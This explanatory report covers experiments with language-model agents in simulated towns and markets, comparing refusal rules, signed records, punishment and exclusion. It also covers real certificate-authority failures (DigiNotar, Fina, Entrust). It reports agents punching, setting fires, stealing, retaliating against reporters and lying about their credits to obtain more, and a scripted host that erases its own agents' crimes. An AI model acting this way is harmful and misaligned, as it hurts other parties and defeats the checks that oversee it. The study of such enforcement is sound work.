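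Every living agent takes a turn each game hour, in which it can move, talk, vote, work, recharge or commit a crime. The four crimes are punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. An agent's energy runs out in six game hours unless it recharges, which costs one credit. An agent that stays at zero energy for ten game hours dies. Agents also have a score called Influence, which rises when they work or take physical actions, including crimes.

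The original prompt describes physical violence as criminal but also lists punching and intimidation among the ways to regain Influence. Akkil and colleagues included the crime tools to create moral dilemmas. Hyland-Wood and colleagues kept most of this text. They do not count the crimes as a failure of the model, because the game includes them as moves.

The versions of the town differ in how the software treats an attempted crime and what happens afterwards.

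| Version | When an agent attempts a crime | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | The crime takes effect | Nothing |
| Signing only | The crime takes effect and leaves a signed record | Nothing |
| Refusal | A rule rejects it | There is no crime to punish |
| Quota | A rule accepts crimes up to a limit and rejects the rest | Nothing |
| Witness proof | The crime takes effect | A report may lead to a sanction |
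| Signed proof | The crime takes effect and leaves a signed record | Every report of a real crime leads to a sanction |

Under witness proof, a report's chance of success equals the share of crimes of that type that police in New South Wales clear up: 48.6 per cent for intimidation, 30 per cent for punching, 21.1 per cent for theft and 6.5 per cent for arson. In every version, the agents' prompt accurately described how enforcement worked.

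The refusal rule is a "type", which *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) defines as a short document that gives meaning to the entries in a shared record. The type sets out which entries count and what each participant may do. Each participant can run these rules on its own computer and reach its own verdict. The record identifies the type by a fingerprint of its exact text, so nobody can change the rules unnoticed.

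In the first three studies, however, one honest program checked every action, kept the only log and judged every report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary central filter could have refused the same tools and an ordinary log could have supplied the same proof. These studies therefore compare refusal with punishment, but do not test whether the checks need to be decentralised. A fourth study, with a dishonest organisation, was meant to test that.

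### Study 1: signing and refusing

In Study 1, the researchers ran seven versions of the town three times each, for three game days. They based the quotas on Australian victimisation rates, multiplied by 1, 10, 30 or 100.

| Version | Crimes per run (range) | Refused attempts per run |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 12.3 (0–33) | 0 |
| Signing only | 8.7 (3–20) | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 29.0 |
| Quota, 1 × Australian rate | 1.3 (1–2) | 12.0 |
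| Quota, 10 × | 7.0 (6–9) | 11.0 |
| Quota, 30 × | 12.3 (0–31) | 24.7 |
| Quota, 100 × | 5.3 (1–13) | 0 |

Signing alone made no clear difference. Runs averaged 12.3 crimes without enforcement and 8.7 with signing, but a single violent run accounted for most of the crimes in each version (33 of 37 without enforcement and 20 of 26 with signing). The version with the highest quota also suggests how much runs vary by chance. Its rule never refused an attempt, so apart from its prompt it had no enforcement either, yet it averaged only 5.3 crimes.

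Refusal reduced crime to zero by design, since the program never carries out a refused action. How agents respond to being refused is less predictable. They made 87 attempts over the three runs, 75 of them in one run, and one agent, Anchor, made 73 of the 87. In one run with a quota, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and then turned to punching, a displacement to a crime the rule still allowed. The researchers conclude that a rule has to cover every harmful action, including the rare ones.

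Refusing crimes did not keep the agents alive. In one of the three refusal runs, all but three agents ran out of energy and died. Some agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging, as also happened in Emergence World.

### Study 2: punishing crimes

For Study 2, the researchers changed the energy rules to prevent these deaths and gave the agents a motive for crime. In the original simulation's logs, crime had brought the offender nothing of value. Now a punch or intimidation earned 80 Influence, a thief could take up to 40 credits, and agents with more Influence earned more for their work. The researchers tried rewards of 20, 40 and 80 Influence and, by a rule they had fixed in advance, used the lowest that produced at least ten crimes a day without enforcement, so the amount of crime in the town is partly a design choice.

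They ran each of the main versions five times, for three game days. The table gives totals over the five runs.

| Version | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Witness proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Signed proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was about 40 per cent higher with witness proof than with no enforcement, and 36 per cent higher with signed proof. Chance could explain much of the increase. The five runs with signed proof had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, so two runs accounted for 212 of the 260.

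Punishment was also too rare for a fair test. An agent could report a crime only at the police station, and few victims went there. Victims reported 16 per cent of crimes under witness proof and 4 per cent under signed proof. Across both versions, agents committed 527 crimes and received 28 sanctions.

The two studies do not settle whether refusal discourages attempts as well as blocking them, though it would make sense if it did, since a refused crime earns nothing. In one study, the agents made 37 attempts under refusal, far fewer than the 191 crimes they committed without enforcement. In the other, Study 1, they made 87 attempts under refusal, more than the 37 crimes they committed without enforcement.

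### Study 3: reports from anywhere

Study 3 changed one rule, so that victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere. The researchers ran only the two punishment versions, five times each, for two game days.

| Version | Crimes | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness proof | 154 | 50 | 21 (42%) |
| Signed proof | 118 | 39 | 36 (92%) |

The change gave punishment a better chance by raising reports to about one for every three crimes in both versions. With signed records, only three reports failed, and none of those matched a crime. Runs with signed records also had 23 per cent fewer crimes in total, and fewer crimes in four of the five pairs. Some runs with signed records reached their spending limit early, so the researchers repeated them with a higher limit. They also reported the incomplete runs, which did not change the result.

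Study 3 had no run without enforcement, so it cannot show whether either kind of punishment was better than none. The closest comparison is Study 2, where agents committed 12.7 crimes per game day without enforcement. In Study 3 they committed 15.4 a day with witness proof and 11.8 with signed proof. By that measure, even the certainty of signed proof hardly reduced crime. The comparison is loose because Study 2 ran for an extra day and crime may not be spread evenly over a run.

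### Anchor and the other nine agents

Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in Study 3 and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its role is "conflict mediator", but its profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The profile describes complacency as the enemy and lists physical confrontations among its recommended ways to create real stakes.

Sanctions had little visible effect on this behaviour. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the offender committed another crime before the run ended. Seven of the eight exceptions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time remained for another crime. Anchor could read that it had been sanctioned, but in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, and its profile included an instruction to create conflict.

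An instruction to create conflict seems to lead to violence with some models and to arguments with others, so the profile alone does not explain the crimes. In Emergence World, an Anchor with the same role ran on Claude and committed no crimes. It proposed a law requiring public research claims to be testable. In a town with mixed models, Anchor ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and committed 3 of 237 crimes, while two other Gemini agents, a resource strategist and a behaviour analyst, committed 216.

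An operator could therefore have changed Anchor's behaviour by rewriting its profile or switching to another model, but nobody in the town played the operator. The sanctions fell on an agent that could not change its own instructions, and no person or company lost anything. The results are evidence about whether punishment deters a model, but not about whether a fine would persuade an operator to change its agent's profile.

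The other nine agents behaved differently. The table below shows crimes per game day to make the two studies easier to compare.

| Version | Anchor, Study 2 | Anchor, Study 3 | Other nine, Study 2 | Other nine, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 10.1 | Not run | 2.6 | Not run |
| Witness proof | 16.6 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Signed proof | 16.7 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

In both studies, the other nine committed fewer than half as many crimes per day with signed proof as without enforcement. They also committed fewer with signed proof than with witness proof (9 versus 18 in Study 2, and 11 versus 28 in Study 3). This is the best evidence of deterrence in the experiment, because these agents remained free to offend and mostly did not. The evidence that witness proof deters crime is weaker, because in Study 3 the nine offended slightly more often under it than they had without enforcement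 in Study 2, even though reporting had become easier.

The agents can hardly have learned from being punished themselves, since those other than Anchor received only three sanctions in total across all ten runs of Study 3. The prompt is a more likely influence. Under signed proof it read, "Every action is signed and recorded; a reported crime is always proven." Under witness proof it said only that a reported crime may be proven. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether the agents responded to certain proof or to the announcement of it. They suggest testing this by pairing signed proof with the weaker statement. Pairing witness proof with a promise of certainty would also help, but it would mean lying to the agents.

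Another simulation suggests that announcing a punishment can be enough to deter crime. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models 10,000 profiles of imaginary people, with details such as income, education and religion. Each simulated person chose once between two legal actions and an illegal one, such as shoplifting from a luxury store. With Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-72B, crime rose sharply when the prompt said that offenders rarely got into trouble, and fell steadily as the described punishment became harsher. No one was punished, since each person made only one decision. The model was playing human beings, so it may have reproduced how people are supposed to react to punishment. Anchor's profile, by contrast, describes a character that seeks out confrontation.

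If a threat works because it is in an agent's instructions, whoever writes those instructions can leave it out. The researchers controlled every prompt in the town, but a company dealing with a stranger's agent does not control that agent's prompt.

### Retaliation against reporters

Reporting a crime exposed the reporter to further attacks. After a proven report, offenders in Study 2 committed 28 crimes against reporters under witness proof and 33 under signed proof, although 25 of the 33 came from a single run. In the shorter Study 3, the figures were 15 and 17.

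It is unclear how much of this was revenge, because Anchor attacked often in a town with only nine possible victims and would have attacked some reporters anyway. The researchers did not compare attacks on reporters with attacks on agents who stayed silent. Whatever Anchor's motive, reporting it did not protect the victim, because the sanction left Anchor free to attack again.

Agents in Emergence World also retaliated without any official punishment. On the first day in the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. When Flora stole Anchor's credits about an hour later, Anchor threatened to put a bounty on Flora. In the mixed town, Flora burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent that had committed no crimes among other Claude agents. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Flora had set fire to three buildings on day 4,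 and it set fire to 12 on day 12, two days after Kade retaliated.

Not all language models retaliate when punished. In a game where players could pay to punish one another, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing others in the next. Retaliation can weaken a system that depends on reports, because victims who expect another attack have a reason not to report.

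### How many reports would make crime unprofitable

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the gain from intimidation with its expected cost. An act of intimidation earns 80 Influence, and a sanction costs the offender 210. Let r be the share of crimes that someone reports and q the chance that a report succeeds. By Becker's condition, crime stops paying when

r × q × 210 > 80.

In Study 3, r was about 0.33. With signed records q is 1, so the expected cost of a crime was 0.33 × 210, or about 69. With witnesses q is 0.486, and the expected cost was about 34. Both figures are below 80, so crime still paid. Solving for r gives the share of crimes that victims and witnesses would have to report:

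- With signed proof, r must exceed 80 ÷ 210, or about 0.38.
- With witness proof, r must exceed 80 ÷ (0.486 × 210), or about 0.78.

When proof is certain, deterrence therefore needs half as much reporting. If every crime in Study 3 had been intimidation, the most common kind, the town with signed proof would have needed about 45 reports, and it had 39. The town with witness proof would have needed about 121, and it had 50.

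More reporting may not be enough to deter crimes that are harder to prove. A punch also earns 80 Influence, but witnesses prove only 30 per cent of punches. If the sanction for a punch is also 210, the expected penalty is 63, less than the 80 gained, even when victims report every punch. To deter punches, the town would need a larger sanction or better proof.

These thresholds depend on the reward the researchers chose. The next table shows the reporting rate needed for each reward they considered, if the sanction stays at 210.

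| Influence earned per crime | Reports needed with signed proof | Reports needed with witness proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 19% | 39% |
| 80 | 38% | 78% |

At the reporting rate in Study 3, a reward of 40 would have made crime unprofitable under signed proof but not under witness proof. The finding that crime paid in both versions therefore depends on the reward size, and is weak evidence about signed records in general.

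The calculation also leaves out the Influence an agent could have gained in the same turn through lawful actions, such as work or friendly gestures. Becker's condition subtracts this from the gain from crime. With signed proof, the reward for a crime exceeds the expected loss by only 11 Influence, so crime would have been the worse choice if a lawful action gained the agent more than 11.

The agents did not behave as if they were making this calculation. If crime paid, all ten should have committed it often, but nine rarely did. In extra runs of Study 2, the researchers removed much of the motive for crime by switching off the effects of Influence. Crime fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. They conclude that an agent's profile mattered more than the expected gain. Overall reporting stayed below the 38 per cent threshold in both punishment versions, so the runs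 did not test what happens above it, but Anchor's record gives little reason to expect it to stop there. The threshold is more useful for an operator who does weigh profit against penalties.

### Refusal and exclusion

The version that stopped crime used a form of refusability. Its rule rejected each criminal action when it arrived, so it didn't depend on the agent being trustworthy or changing its behaviour. In the design that Hyland-Wood and colleagues propose, every party would run this check for itself. The result therefore supports refusing harmful actions over punishing them later, and is not evidence against letting other parties refuse.

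The experiment hardly tested exclusion. A sanctioned agent lost Influence but stayed in the town with the same tools. In Emergence World, the agents can remove an agent if 70 per cent vote for it. The researchers point out that reputations and votes to remove an offender had little time to develop in runs of two or three days.

In Study 3, Anchor received an average of 5.4 sanctions per run, so a rule that banned agents after three proven crimes would probably have removed it in many runs. Anchor committed 86 per cent of the crimes, so removing it could have greatly reduced crime, whether or not Anchor cared about punishment.

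The ban would have come sooner with signed records than with witnesses. Agents committed about 3.3 crimes per sanction with signed records and about 7.3 with witnesses, so a third sanction would come after roughly 10 crimes rather than about 22. Certain proof may therefore do more to incapacitate offenders than to deter them. A ban would also have been easy to enforce in the town, because Anchor could not come back under a new name.

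Refusal by separate parties has limits too. In the type system, a rule can depend only on what came before an action, not on what someone else is doing at the same time. Two agents could each spend the same credit at once, and the rule might allow both payments. Participants would see the double spending afterwards, but they would still need a signed record and some procedure to settle the conflict.

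### How far the results apply

All the agents ran on one model, which the researchers chose because an earlier version had behaved so badly. With a less violent model, there would be fewer crimes for refusal to stop, and punishment might work better. Akkil and colleagues also found that Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. These figures come from one run of each town, but they suggest that ten copies of the same model may be an unusually harsh setting.

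Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran each version three to five times and did no significance tests. The result of zero crimes under refusal is reliable because it follows from the design. The differences between the two kinds of punishment are much less certain, and they largely reflect the behavior of one character, Anchor, who committed most of the crimes. A simulation with several offenders who have ordinary motives, such as earning credits, would test deterrence better.

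The researchers also have a stake in the outcome, since Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the CoordX protocol that signs the records, and all three designed the type system that refuses actions. To limit the effect of this stake, they fixed their hypotheses and methods before the main runs of each study, reported every run and released the code and data. Some of the results are unfavourable to their protocol, including the nearly equal totals for signed and witness proof in Study 2. Their stake could still have influenced the design, because they chose the model, the reward for crime and the crimes that the rule had to recognise.

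The rule could recognise those crimes just by checking which tool an agent was calling, because each crime had its own tool. But an agent that leaks a customer's bank details uses the same email tool as one that sends an invoice, so a ban on the tool would stop both. The agents also had no way to attack the program that enforced the rule, which a real intruder would try to do.

Agents under the refusal rule could still insult, mislead or conspire against one another in ordinary messages, and the researchers did not measure how often they did. Emergence World shows that this omission can be serious. The Claude agents there committed no crimes with the crime tools, but Akkil and colleagues verified more lies from them than from the agents in any other town. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none, although the town's accounts showed that it had some. A rule against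 the four crime tools would have refused nothing in that town, including these requests.

A stricter rule could catch more of these harms, but it would also block useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed four of the 39 tools and did not measure how much useful work honest agents lost. To indicate how much might be lost, they cite results for CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in data. Agents completed 84 per cent of their tasks without any defence and 77 per cent with CaMeL, and a stricter policy reduced the CaMeL figure to 67 per cent.

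## Dishonest record keepers: the simulated town and web certificates

In the first three studies of the simulated town, one honest program kept the only log and judged every report. When companies deal with each other, whoever keeps the log may be a party to the dispute. For example, an online marketplace that sells its own goods could delete complaints about them. In Study 4, Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the record keeper cheats. The same problem arises with the certificates that identify websites, where the evidence comes from real failures.

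### Study 4: a host that cheats

The researchers divided the ten agents at random among three organisations. Organisation C got four agents, including Anchor, the town's main offender, while A and B got three each. Software refused calls to the four crime tools, and agents could report any crime that got through. Each version ran five times, for two game days per run.

In two versions, C hosted the town. It ran the program that refused crimes, held the only log and judged every report. In the other two, each organisation checked every action against a shared record. C was honest in one version of each kind. In the other, its operator cheated in three ways:

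- It let its own agents' crimes through.
- It deleted those crimes from the log it held.
- Every four game hours, it had one of its agents falsely accuse a random agent of A or B of intimidation.

The cheats were fixed scripts, so no language model chose them. C still enforced the rules honestly on the other organisations' agents.

| Version | Crimes | Refused attempts | Complaints proven | False reports proven |
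|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | No crimes to prove | None filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | No crimes to prove | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | No crimes to prove | 0 of 55 |

An honest host stopped crime as effectively as the shared record did. When the host cheated, Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 32 against agents of A and B and 39 against C's own agents. Agents of A and B also received 55 sanctions for crimes that never happened.

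False convictions weaken deterrence as well as harming the innocent. Becker's condition assumes that people who obey the rules go unpunished. If p₁ is the chance of a sanction for someone who offends and p₀ the chance for someone who does not, a sanction F deters an offence with gain g only when

(p₁ − p₀) × F > g.

In the town, a crime gains the offender 80 and a sanction takes away 210. A 50 per cent chance of punishment would create an expected loss of 105, enough to deter the crime. But if innocent agents face a 20 per cent chance of the same sanction, offending adds only 63 (0.3 × 210) to the expected loss, which is less than the 80 gained, so offending is still worthwhile. C's agents faced no risk of punishment because their operator erased the evidence.

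### Why the shared record resisted the cheats

Under the shared record, an action took effect only if all the organisations other than the actor's own accepted it. A report succeeded only if the organisations other than the accused's found the signed crime in the record. Seventy-nine times, one of C's agents attempted a crime and C's software accepted the action, but A and B refused it. When C accused an agent of A, B looked for the crime in its own copy of the record and found nothing.

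The zeros in the table follow from these rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues called them checks, not hypotheses, and would have treated the runs as invalid if any check had failed. The runs confirm that the software worked as designed, but they could hardly have shown that the design was bad. The shared record was also never needed as evidence of a real crime, because refusals prevented them all. One honest program still collected the organisations' verdicts and ran the town.

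The researchers did not test collusion, but its likely effects follow from the rules. If B joined C, a crime by C's agent would still fail because A also has to accept it, so one honest organisation is enough to stop it. A false accusation against A is more dangerous, because only B and C judge it. They could convict an innocent agent if they only had to state that they had seen the crime. Requiring them to produce the crime itself, signed by the agent, would prevent this, because they do not have the agent's signing key.

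The same rules give every organisation a veto. C could have refused A's lawful purchases, for example, although it was not scripted to. A and B could show from the record that the refusal was wrong, but the purchase would still not go through. If any two organisations could approve an action, C would lose its veto, but B and C together could approve a crime.

### Agents that kept complaining

The agents of A and B kept reporting crimes even when their complaints had no effect, and they did not retaliate. The researchers had expected them to stop reporting or strike back. Under the cheating host, they suffered 11 crimes on the first day and 21 on the second, and their complaints rose from 3 to 24. They made 5 refused attempts to attack C's agents, compared with 6 under the honest host. No agent proposed removing any of C's agents from the town, although the rules allowed it.

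In all four versions, the agents' prompt included the sentence "A reported crime is proven from the record", which gave them a reason to trust the host but was false when the host cheated. They did not discover the fraud within two game days. They might respond differently to a fraud they knew about.

Removing C's agents would also have missed the culprit. C's agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints themselves, and their operator erased those crimes from the record too. Leaving the platform would have been an effective response for A and B, but the simulated agents didn't have that option, although a company would.

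### One rule document, one verdict

If several organisations check each action separately, the honest ones have to agree, or they will block one another by mistake. In the town, they applied a shared rule document, called a type. In *CoordX Types*, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let a rule read only an entry, the entries above it and any others it cites. The rule cannot consult a clock, a website or anything else outside the record. The number of repetitions in each loop is fixed before the loop starts, so every check finishes. Two organisations that hold the same readable entries therefore reach the same verdict, whatever order the entries arrived in. If an organisation lacks an entry or cannot decrypt it, the software marks the result as waiting, sealed or unverified rather than guessing.

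One example is a document that several people must approve in order. One rule rejects the document if its author is also an approver, and another accepts a decision only from the next approver in line. If the third approver signs before the second, every participant's software refuses the signature but keeps it in the record. If the first approver posts both a yes and a no in reply to the same draft, the rules accept both, just as they could accept two simultaneous payments of the same credit. The software then marks the draft as contended.

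The rules cannot check whether an approver read the document or whether its text is misleading. They also have no clock, so they cannot enforce a deadline by themselves. A named participant acts as timekeeper and closes the round by posting a signed entry. Everyone can see who closed it, but they have to take the timekeeper's word for the time. A timekeeper with an interest in the outcome could close a call for bids early, and every organisation's software would accept the result.

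### DigiNotar: an issuer with unreliable records

When a browser opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browser and operating system makers each keep a list of authorities they trust, and any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site. Cloudflare points out in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that one bad issuer is therefore enough to put everyone at risk.

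In 2011, the best record of what an issuer had signed was the issuer's own. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar repairs a routine test, finds false certificates and revokes them |
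| 28 July | DigiNotar learns that someone in Iran has checked the status of a false certificate |
| 28 August | A Gmail user reports a browser warning about a false Google certificate |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust, and most browser makers that have not already done so follow |
| 5 September | DigiNotar formally reports the break-in to the police |
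| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

By the end of July, DigiNotar's staff believed they had contained the attack, but they had missed the Google certificate. DigiNotar received requests to check that certificate's status from 4 August, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, while attackers used it to intercept traffic to Google. The requests came from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The attack was exposed when Chrome, which ran an additional check on certificates for Google's own sites, warned a user. The check protected that user and gave outsiders their first evidence of the attack, 49 days after the first false certificate.

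DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the lack of a log entry no longer showed that a certificate had not been issued. Nobody could tell the good certificates from the bad, so the industry's standards required revoking every certificate the affected authorities had issued. An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but the audits had not prevented this.

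The distrust punished DigiNotar for poor security but did not affect the intruder. A script on one of DigiNotar's servers carried a signature that investigators had also found after a March 2011 break-in at Comodo, another certificate authority. The same person or group may have moved from one issuer to the next.

### Public certificate logs

The DigiNotar attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that no issuer controls. It works as follows:

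1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the name and sends a preliminary certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp.
3. The browser rejects the certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody requested.

The logs are append-only. A log takes a fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing an old certificate would change that final fingerprint, which anyone can check. DigiCert, itself a certificate authority, says in *How it works* that using several independent logs stops an issuer from hiding a mistake with one log operator's help.

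A log accepts wrongly issued certificates as well as valid ones. Its purpose is to let people find mistakes after they happen. It still depends on a refusal in step 3, because an issuer could otherwise hide a certificate by leaving it out of the log. An unlogged certificate won't work in browsers that require logging, whether or not the issuer fears punishment.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

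Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Someone who held the secret key for one of these certificates and could intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina.

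Fina had entered the certificates in the public logs, yet the first public report in Cloudflare's timeline dates from 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare operates one of the logs and runs a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates, but its own monitoring failed. The alerts did not cover numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. For the names they did cover, they produced too many results for staff to review by hand, so Cloudflare had not switched them on for all of its names.

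Staff also misjudged two direct reports, on 2 and 3 September. Cloudflare reacted only after Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, listed on a public mailing list three certificates that were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning, less than 20 hours after Cloudflare's team saw the message. The evidence had been public and hard to dispute all along. Of the four steps towards a sanction, the log made proof easy but did little to help with noticing until an outsider looked.

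Readers of the mailing list looked for more bad certificates, and by the next day they had found a Fina certificate for an address that belongs to Oracle, others for private network addresses, and some for names that contained spaces. An automated format check before issue could have caught the last two kinds, but Fina didn't use one. It would probably not have caught the certificates for 1.1.1.1, because that is a properly formed address that belongs to someone else.

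Fina said its staff had issued the certificates for internal tests, entered the address by mistake and destroyed the keys (Perincic, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*). Cloudflare cannot verify that the keys are gone, but it found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Fina had revoked nine of the 12 before the public report, some within minutes, without recognising that it had broken the rules. Its periodic reviews sampled customers' certificates but not its own test certificates. Afterwards it changed its procedures, trained its staff, added the format check and had an extra outside audit, whose report arrived in February 2026.

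Most people were safe regardless of the logs, because Chrome, Apple, Mozilla and Android had never included Fina in their default lists, so their users' devices would have rejected the certificates from the first day. Microsoft's list did include Fina. Cloudflare also considers the discovery lucky, because most programs that look up internet addresses accept certificates that are in no log. If Fina had kept the 12 certificates out of the logs, those programs would still have accepted them, provided they trusted Fina.

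### The cost of excluding an issuer

Revoking a certificate affects one site, while distrusting an issuer affects every site that bought certificates from it. The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar, and the break-in almost took most government websites offline, according to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011). *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) announced that Microsoft would delay its update blocking DigiNotar's certificates in the Netherlands by a week, at the government's request. The minister responsible, Piet Hein Donner, told CIO (2011) that immediate withdrawal would disrupt or even block automated communication between computers. DigiNotar's government certificates stayed in use until 28 September, 25 days after the government publicly withdrew its trust. During the delay, Dutch users had to rely on an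 issuer that investigators could no longer vouch for.

Browser makers can now exclude an issuer more gently. On 27 June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Chrome would stop trusting certificates issued from 12 November by Entrust, an established American authority. Those certificates would trigger a warning, while earlier ones would keep working until they expired. DigiCert, a competitor that was courting Entrust's customers, lists similar cut-off dates for Apple and Mozilla later in November. Companies could choose to keep trusting Entrust on their own computers.

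Public logs make such a cut-off enforceable. An issuer writes the start date on its own certificates and could backdate them to get around the cut-off, so Chrome uses the timestamp from the log, which Entrust does not control. Browser makers could not set a similar cut-off for DigiNotar because they had no reliable list of its earlier certificates.

Chrome's security team, quoted in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, said it stopped trusting Entrust because of six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and no measurable progress after public incident reports. So Entrust had kept breaking the rules for years even though its failures were public and DigiNotar's fate was well known. One case is not enough to tell how many other issuers behaved better because they feared exclusion. But excluding an issuer does more harm when more websites depend on it, so a large issuer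 may reasonably expect browser makers to hesitate.

Entrust's exclusion was also incomplete. Cloudflare reports that Entrust arranged for another authority, SSL.com, to supply its customers with trusted certificates. The exclusion protects users of the main browsers, because Entrust can no longer vouch for new websites there, but it is a weaker punishment because Entrust could keep much of its business.

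## A simulated market: punishing, avoiding or blocking cheats

Researchers can compare fines with exclusion in a simulation, but they can't rerun the Entrust case with fines. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, put AI traders in a market under eight sets of rules and added cheats in three waves. Honest traders did best with a mediator that made cheating impossible. When they had to pay to punish cheats, they did worse than with no added rules. Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment, but no punishment could have deterred the cheats, which they had programmed to steal in every trade.

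### How the market works

Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents trade three goods. Each agent can produce only one of the goods, and loses 1 unit of utility (the game's measure of welfare) for each item it produces. It gains 3 units for each item of the other two goods it consumes. Agents barter directly. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

Each agent starts with seven to nine neighbours and can trade only with them. It can see how often each partner has cheated and can warn others in public or private messages. Ng and Shen told every agent that it owed nobody loyalty and should maximise only its own utility.

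They ran each set of rules once, for 200 rounds. Four cheats joined at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight at round 151. After that, 16 of the 34 traders were cheats.

| Rules | What they add | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Two traders can hand an exchange to a neutral program, which swaps the goods so that neither can cheat | Prevention |
| Cutting links | Traders see public scores, drop neighbours and ask for new ones | Exclusion, guided by reputation |
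| Regulator | A program watches for cheating, low output and few completed trades. It warns, then fines 2, 4 or 6, then suspends for three rounds | Punishment, then temporary exclusion |
| No added rules | Only messages and memory | Each trader's own refusals |
| Contracts | Two traders can sign delivery terms, and whoever breaks them pays the other 6 | Punishment |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score for each trader | Reputation |
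| Court | A victim pays 1 to complain. A guilty trader pays 5 and the victim receives 3. A rejected complaint costs the victim another 2 | Punishment |
| Private sanctions | Any trader can anonymously pay 1 to take 3 from another | Punishment |

### What honest traders earned

The table shows the average utility of an honest trader, added up over each block of 50 rounds.

| Rules | No cheats | 4 cheats | 8 cheats | 16 cheats | Total |
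|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1556 |
| Cutting links | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1352 |
| Regulator | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1288 |
| No added rules | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1105 |
| Court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Private sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

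Each set of rules was run only once in this comparison, so chance may explain the smaller gaps. A later run of mediation scored 14 per cent higher than the first, even though Ng and Shen had meant its attack to be more harmful. If chance can change a result that much, only mediation, the court and private sanctions clearly differ from having no added rules.

Without added rules, utility fell by only 11 per cent between the first 50 rounds and the last 50, although nearly half the traders were thieves by then. Agents could remember who had cheated them and reject those traders' later offers, so they already had a simple form of refusal.

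The 18 original agents also had little reason to cheat one another. An agent that takes goods without paying keeps an item that it cannot use and could replace for only 1, whereas an honest one-for-one exchange earns it 2. Cheating therefore leaves the agent worse off as soon as it drives away a regular partner. The market tested deterrence only weakly for these agents and did not test it for the programmed cheats. The ranking mostly shows how well each set of rules kept cheats away from their victims, and how much the rules burdened everyone else.

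The first column shows those costs most clearly because there were no cheats yet. The court and private sanctions were already behind by 112 and 129. Mediation was ahead by 41, and a constant lead of that size would account for 164 of its final lead of 347. The regulator made no difference at first, then kept utility steady while utility fell in the market without added rules. Fines could not change the cheats' behaviour, so any benefit probably came from the suspensions, which kept them out for three rounds at a time.

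### Why paying to punish failed

A trader who pays for a private sanction bears the whole cost, but all the cheat's neighbours benefit if it then behaves better. Each trader would therefore rather leave the punishing to others, a problem economists call second-order free-riding. Ng and Shen say this is why private sanctions came last. They blame the court's result on the filing fee and the risk of a further fine, which they say discouraged complaints.

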